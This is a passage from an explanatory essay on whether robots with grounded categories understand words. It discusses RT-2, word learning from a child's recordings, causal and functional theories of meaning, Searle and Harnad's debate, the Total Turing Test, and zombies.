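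This answers part of the worry about captions, because a network can connect some words to things using ordinary speech to a child, without millions of descriptions written for the internet. But the words in the transcripts were already separated, whereas robots such as Nakamura's had to find them in a stream of sound. The child also helped a good deal by turning towards interesting things and picking them up, while the network had no control over what the video showed.

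In 2025, Vong and Lake used automatic transcripts to extend the study to all three children in the same collection, since one child's recordings might have been unusually helpful. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects, although what they learned differed from child to child.

### When the model controls a robot

A *vision-language model* takes in images as well as text, and researchers can train one further to control a robot. Google DeepMind did this with RT-2, which it presented in 2023, and many later systems use the same approach. The developers started with a model trained on images and text from the web, then added recordings of robots at work, with each movement written as a string of tokens. Given a camera image and an instruction, RT-2 produces the next movement the same way it would produce the next word.

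Unlike the octopus, a robot of this kind may be able to pick up a coconut when asked, even if no coconut appeared in the robot recordings. In situations outside its robot training, RT-2 succeeded about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model without the web data. The robot's word "coconut" is linked to coconuts through a camera and an arm, and this link would remain even if nobody interpreted the robot's output.

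The category still comes largely from people. Many vision-language models process images with networks such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. Wu and colleagues found heads that behaved like their aggregate heads in one full-sized model, LLaVA, but noted that its image features already contained information from language. People write captions about what they find worth writing down, so they may call an object a "bottle" without mentioning how slippery it is or how much water is left.

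RT-2's developers found a similar limit. The web data helped the robot apply its movements to new objects, but the robot learned new movements only from the robot recordings.

Touch and sound can supply some of what captions leave out. *Beyond Sight* reports that using these senses as well as vision raised a robot's success rates by more than 20 per cent over the comparison methods, and that the robot could follow instructions combining how an object looked with how it felt. Higuera and colleagues' touch network, which learned from unlabelled data, raised success in handling objects by 63 per cent compared with a program trained directly on images from the touch sensor. The higher success rates show that a robot handles things better with more senses. Only the combined instructions test whether those senses add anything to the meaning of its words, and in that system people had supplied the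 language that linked the senses.

Adding senses may not be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to continue these recordings would have the richest possible links between words and sensations, but it would learn only from people's contact with the world, much as a language model does. They conclude that a body and extra senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

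A robot trained only on demonstrations is in a similar position while it learns, because it copies movements that people chose. When it acts, though, its motors and touch sensors can give it information that no caption supplied. Suppose the captions led it to treat a full bottle as empty, and it drops the bottle because its grip is too weak. It may drop the next full bottle too if its training ended before it went to work, but if it can use the failure to distinguish full bottles from empty ones, it has corrected a category it got from people.

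## Does a robot with grounded categories understand?

The answer depends on what we mean by "understand". Suppose a household robot has looked at, squeezed and shaken a red china cup, along with a few dozen other objects. It has grouped the cup with similar things, and someone has told it that the word for them is "cup". We could then be asking about any of four abilities:

| Kind of understanding | What the robot would need |
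|---|---|
| Prediction and action | It can predict how the cup will behave and handle it accordingly |
| Reference | Its word "cup" stands for cups |
| Answerability to error | It can be wrong about whether something is a cup, and can find out |
| Conscious grasp | It feels like something for the robot to think about the cup |

Robots can already make some of these predictions. Philosophers disagree about what reference and error require, and nobody has a test for conscious grasp.

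### Predicting how the cup will feel

Araki and colleagues "strongly believe" that predicting an object's unobserved properties is a basis of "true understanding". A home contains too many objects for engineers to describe in advance, so a robot will keep encountering unfamiliar ones. From the look of a new cup, it can infer how hard the cup will feel, what sound it will make and which words describe it.

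The claim is reasonable, especially as they call it only a basis. A program that labels photographs can print "cup" without predicting anything else about the object. Our robot's category connects the look of a cup with its feel, so the robot could choose a suitable grip for a new cup before touching it.

But many simple devices also respond usefully to their surroundings. We say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and Searle calls this a metaphor that comes naturally because our tools serve our purposes. He accepts that understanding has degrees, since he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he thinks his car and adding machine understand nothing. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats could be said to have beliefs, Searle objected that a theory of mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats.

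The robot does much more than the door, because it combines evidence from several senses and applies it to new objects. Still, its predictions cover only what it has recorded. Its data don't show that a cup holds tea only when the opening is at the top, or that china breaks.

Text could fill some of these gaps. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats grounding as a practical problem that algorithms can solve to some extent. In its example, a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, is useless alone, but a much shorter text in both Linear A and English would let us read the whole encyclopaedia. Similarly, a robot that can already pick out cups could use the sentence "china cups break when you drop them".

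More predictions would therefore make the robot more capable, but they would not determine what its category is about, because a robot can predict the feel of cups very well and still put bowls in the same category.

### Is a bowl a mistake?

Suppose the robot says "cup" for 100 objects in a month, of which 90 are cups and 10 are small bowls. We could say that it was wrong ten times, or that its word means "cup or bowl" and it was right every time. We can't use its accuracy to choose between these interpretations, because we have to assume that the word means "cup" before we can call the robot 90 per cent accurate.

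This is the *problem of error*, which Christiansen and Chater raised with their example of shadows that people mistake for a person. If nothing could count as a mistake about cups, it is hard to see how the robot could have beliefs about them.

According to *causal theories*, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a strict version, in which a state carries the information that something is a cup only if the probability that it is a cup, given that state, is 1. For our robot, the probability is 90 / 100, or 0.9, so its state doesn't carry this information. It does carry the information that the object is a cup *or* a bowl, because the probability of that is 1. No state can carry false information in this sense, so the theory doesn't allow for a state that is wrong about its object.

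Dretske therefore added a learning period. A teacher corrects the robot until it says "cup" only for cups, and this training fixes the word's meaning. If a bowl later triggers the word, the robot has made a mistake.

Jerry Fodor objected that a bowl would also have triggered the word during the lessons if the teacher had shown one, so the lessons never ruled bowls out. A further difficulty for robots like Araki's is that their online method updates the categories with every new object, so nothing marks the end of the learning period.

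Fodor's own solution, from the late 1980s, was to ask which causal link depends on the other. Suppose a person in a dim kitchen mistakes a bowl for a cup. The bowl makes the person think "cup" only because cups do and the bowl looks like one. If cups stopped having this effect, bowls would stop too, but cups would still have it if bowls stopped, perhaps because someone turned on the light. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*, and on his theory it is why the person's thought is about cups.

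The robot may not pass this test. Suppose it groups objects by roundness, hardness and how they ring. An engineer could make the program reject things without handles, and cups would still trigger the word. The engineer could just as easily make it reject things with handles, and bowls would still trigger the word. Neither the word's link to cups nor its link to bowls depends on the other, so the category seems to cover both cups and bowls.

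Ruth Millikan's theory, also from the 1980s, bases a signal's meaning on how animals use it rather than on what causes it. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and the other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap still means danger, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. The meaning comes from the signal's *function*, the past effect that explains why beavers still use it.

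Suppose our robot uses its "cup" state to choose something to fill with hot tea and carry by the handle, and has kept doing so because this worked. It worked only with objects that had handles, so it is an error when a bowl triggers the state, however often that happens. Suppose another robot has the same category but uses it only to decide what goes on the top rack of the dishwasher. Small bowls fit there just as well, so nothing in how this robot uses the category makes it an error to include them.

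Function doesn't fix the meaning precisely, since a small jug would also do for carrying tea. A state's function also depends on its history. If an identical robot came together by accident this morning, its states would have no functions yet, so on Millikan's theory they would not be about anything. This is hard to accept if understanding depends on what the robot can do now.

Araki's program selected the versions of its model that best predicted people's words. On a theory like Millikan's, the surviving categories plausibly have the function of matching people's usage, so a robot that calls bowls "cups" is wrong if people don't call them that. A program that clustered the same objects without words would lack this standard, because it would have selected its categories only for fitting the sensor data.

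Araki's robot relies on what people say to discover such a mistake, but a robot with a goal could discover it for itself. If it has to carry tea and reaches for a handle that isn't there, it has evidence that the object was the wrong kind.

Harnad makes a related point with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might first apply the word "gold" to fool's gold and find the real metal only later. Harnad thinks "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been *trying* to pick out all along. This explanation works for people who want a particular metal, but not for a robot that only groups its data. This limit fits Müller's argument that, without goals, no use of a symbol is more successful than another.

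A robot can detect that it has failed even if someone else set its goal. But if an engineer gave it the task of carrying tea, a spill may matter only to the person waiting for the tea.

### Searle inside the robot

Searle denied in 1980 that any of this would help a program-controlled robot understand. He was answering the *robot reply*, which says that a computer would understand if we put it in a robot that could see with a camera, walk about and hammer nails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, according to this reply, the symbols in the Chinese room have no causal relations to the things they apply to, and a robot's body would supply those relations.

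Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. For our cup, he might receive a slip showing that entry 212 occurred nine times. He uses his tables to work out the most probable category and sends out another number, and the arm picks up the cup. The camera has only given him more symbols, and he has done all the computation without finding out that there is a cup or an arm.

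In Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, the answer is that Searle has not done everything the robot does. The camera turns light into electrical signals, and the sensors in the hand do the same with pressure. Harnad calls such devices *transducers* and points out that their work is not computation. A computer can simulate a camera, but the simulation doesn't respond to light, just as a simulated aeroplane doesn't fly. Searle therefore has two options:

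1. He can take only the numbers that come from the camera. He is then only part of the robot, so his failure to see the cup doesn't show that the whole robot fails to see it.
2. He can look at the cup himself, in place of the camera. But then he does see it.

Searle could memorise the rules to answer the objection that the whole Chinese room understands, but he can't memorise a robot's camera. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) therefore says the same objection would be "perfectly correct" in the robot's case.

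In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), Searle wrote that the robot has no more means of getting from symbols to meanings than the room does. He accepted that his argument might not refute Harnad's proposal, but asked why anyone should believe that transducers and computation together have the causal powers of a brain. Harnad answered in *Harnad responds* that his choice of transducers was not arbitrary, because much of the nervous system consists of sensory and motor equipment and internal analogue copies of its signals.

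Harnad seems right that Searle cannot carry out his experiment on the whole robot. But this only removes an argument against the robot's understanding, and does not show that the robot sees or understands anything. Searle sees the cup because he has eyes and a brain, which the robot's camera lacks.

The reply also supports our robot less than it supports the one Harnad had in mind. Once the sensors have produced their readings, everything from the codebook to the category is computation that Searle could do on paper. Harnad expected a successful robot to rely on analogue processes well beyond its sensors, and to have no separate program that did all the thinking. A camera attached to an ordinary computer is closer to the design he had criticised. But he added that light produces only a code at the human retina too. If turning light into code and processing it makes a robot a mere rule-follower,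 the same would seem to be true of us.

### The Total Turing Test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine exchanges written messages with people. He thought that if they can't tell it from a person, it would be arbitrary to deny that it is intelligent. Harnad objected that people do much more than write messages. In his *Total Turing Test*, a robot must do everything that people can do in the world of objects and other people, and its performance must be indistinguishable from a person's, though it doesn't have to look human.

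Our robot would need to find the red cup in a full sink, notice a crack in it, and discuss whether it was worth keeping. It would also have to do everything else people do, for as long as anyone wanted to test it.

Harnad asks for so much because of what he calls the *convergence argument*. Many different machines could do one small task, so success at that task is little evidence that a machine works as we do. Harnad compares this to finding laws of motion. We could invent endless wrong laws that hold for only some objects in some situations, but far fewer that fit *all* motion. Sorting 50 household objects is also a small task. A probabilistic model and a self-organising map might do it equally well, so we could not learn how people recognise cups from the success of either.

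Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the written test without the abilities of a robot. In 1991, he found it hard to imagine a machine talking coherently about objects indefinitely without having encountered any. Language models trained only on text have made this much easier to imagine, although they cannot pass the robotic test.

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad arranges such tests in a hierarchy that rises from small tasks to written conversation, then to everything a robot can do with its senses and body, and finally to matching a person's internal workings too. Searle would want at least some of the internal match. He compares Turing's test to inferring that an electric engine and a petrol engine have the same internal states because they produce the same power. But he requires a machine to share only the *relevant* causal powers of the brain, and Harnad asks how we could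 identify those without looking at what they enable a system to do.

Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, also points out a tension in Harnad's position. Harnad recommends a stronger behavioural test while claiming that no behaviour is even probable evidence of a mind. Harnad did write that he had no evidence that anyone else had a mind, since he could observe only his own. If that is true, requiring the machine to have arms and a camera doesn't make the test any better at detecting consciousness.

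Hauser's criticism seems right about conscious understanding. It weakens the convergence argument less, because that argument concerns the mechanisms that could produce all our abilities. Studying a robot that could do everything we do would still teach us a great deal about how a system can recognise cups and talk about them, whether or not the robot was conscious.

### Does meaning have to be felt?

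Harnad wrote in 1990 that a system's symbols have meaning of their own if it passes his formal and behavioural tests, though this might not capture *subjective* meaning. He was more cautious in his 2003 encyclopedia entry, writing that grounding is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient, because words in a head have two properties that words on a page lack: consciousness and the ability to pick out what they refer to.

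A robot that could do everything we can might still be a *zombie*, which in philosophy is a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. It would fetch a cup and ask whether you wanted milk, without meaning anything by the question.

Harnad had already taken a stronger position in his 1993 reply to Searle. He wrote that there is only one kind of meaning, the kind his thoughts have when he thinks that the cat is on the mat and has something in mind. Thinking this feels like something, and he took that feeling to be the essential feature of meaning. Everything else, such as a sentence in a book, is only *interpretable* as meaningful by someone who has such thoughts. He left open whether a grounded robot would have meaning of its own or only a stronger form of this borrowed meaning. More recently, in *Vector Grounding?*, a response to Coelho Mollo and Millière, he wrote that he doesn't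 really know what "intrinsic meaning" means.

Philosophers usually distinguish the question of how a thought can be *about* a cup from why it feels like something to have the thought. In *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem*, Harnad argues that the first question depends on the second. Even if our robot picked out cups as reliably as a person, talked about them sensibly and discovered its own mistakes, someone might still insist that its states were not really about cups. Harnad thinks feeling is the only thing we could identify that such a robot would be missing.

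Causal and functional theories offer an answer, since a robot with the wrong history might lack the right links or functions. But we could also use these theories to work out what to add, and once we added it, Harnad could ask his question again.

Words for feelings are a special case. *What would "feel" mean to a Zombie?* asks what a zombie would mean if it said it knew what something feels like. A robot could link "hot" to a thermometer and learn that people put down hot cups quickly. But if it had no sensations, it could not link "it feels hot to me" to a sensation of its own, as we do. It might still use the phrase to talk about other people's sensations. The word "cup" seems different, because the cup is on the table whether or not anyone feels anything.

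Harnad doubts that there could be zombies, which would act as if they had feelings but have none. In a discussion on Consciousness Online, he called it unlikely that anything could pass the robotic test without really understanding, and equally unlikely that it could pass without feeling. But he sees no way to check, because only the robot could know whether it feels, and a zombie would give the same answers as a robot that does.

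Searle also ties meaning to consciousness, but less tightly. He says that mental processes are conscious or *potentially* conscious. His version seems better, because someone asleep still understands the word "cup" in an ordinary sense. Harnad's version is harder to reconcile with this, and he admitted that it was a problem for the idea of unconscious thoughts.

### The functionalist reply

*Functionalists* hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays. On this view, understanding "cup" would mean having states that connect seeing cups, expecting things of them, handling them and talking about them in the right way. A machine with states connected in this way would understand the word, whatever it was made of. In 1989, Harnad called himself a *robotic* functionalist because he counted sensing and moving, as well as computation, among the relevant roles.

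One version of the reply appears in Searle's own 1980 paper. It describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and it claims that we would surely say the robot understands. Searle agrees that we would find this conclusion irresistible as long as we knew nothing more about the robot. But if we found out that a formal program produced its behaviour, he thinks we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

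Searle contrasts this with apes and dogs. He says we attribute minds to them because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. A functionalist can reply that we would still attribute minds to animals if we could explain how they work. If neuroscientists explained every movement of a dog fetching a stick, we would still think the dog knew where the stick was. Searle would answer that neurons have the power to produce a mind and programs do not, but the dispute is about whether a machine can have this power.

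The Chinese room doesn't settle the dispute either, because Searle lacks both the feeling of understanding the characters and the ability to use them to find a hamburger. A functionalist can say that the missing ability explains why he doesn't understand. To show that feeling matters separately, we would need someone who had all the abilities and lacked only the feeling. That person would be a zombie, and whether zombies are possible is in question.

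Functionalists can also use Harnad's own view of consciousness against him. He thinks that feeling can have no independent effect on behaviour unless we accept *dualism*, the view that mind and matter are separate and each has causal powers. He also argues that evolution could not have selected for feeling, since a feeling with no effects can't help an organism survive or reproduce. If feeling is what makes words meaningful, then meaning in this sense plays no part in explaining why anyone says anything, and a double of Harnad that felt nothing would have written the same papers about felt meaning.

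This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't prove the view false. Harnad accepts that scientific models must leave feeling out, but replies that each of us knows from our own case what a zombie would lack. Functionalists have to explain why this seems so obvious, or show that nothing could have all our abilities and lack feeling.

Müller concludes that the only sensible grounding problem is how to explain and reproduce the behavioural ability and function of meaning in artificial agents. This is a useful problem for robot builders, because they can test whether a robot distinguishes the cup from the bowl and learns from a spill. But if understanding also requires feeling, nobody knows whether a robot that passed every such test would understand the word "cup".
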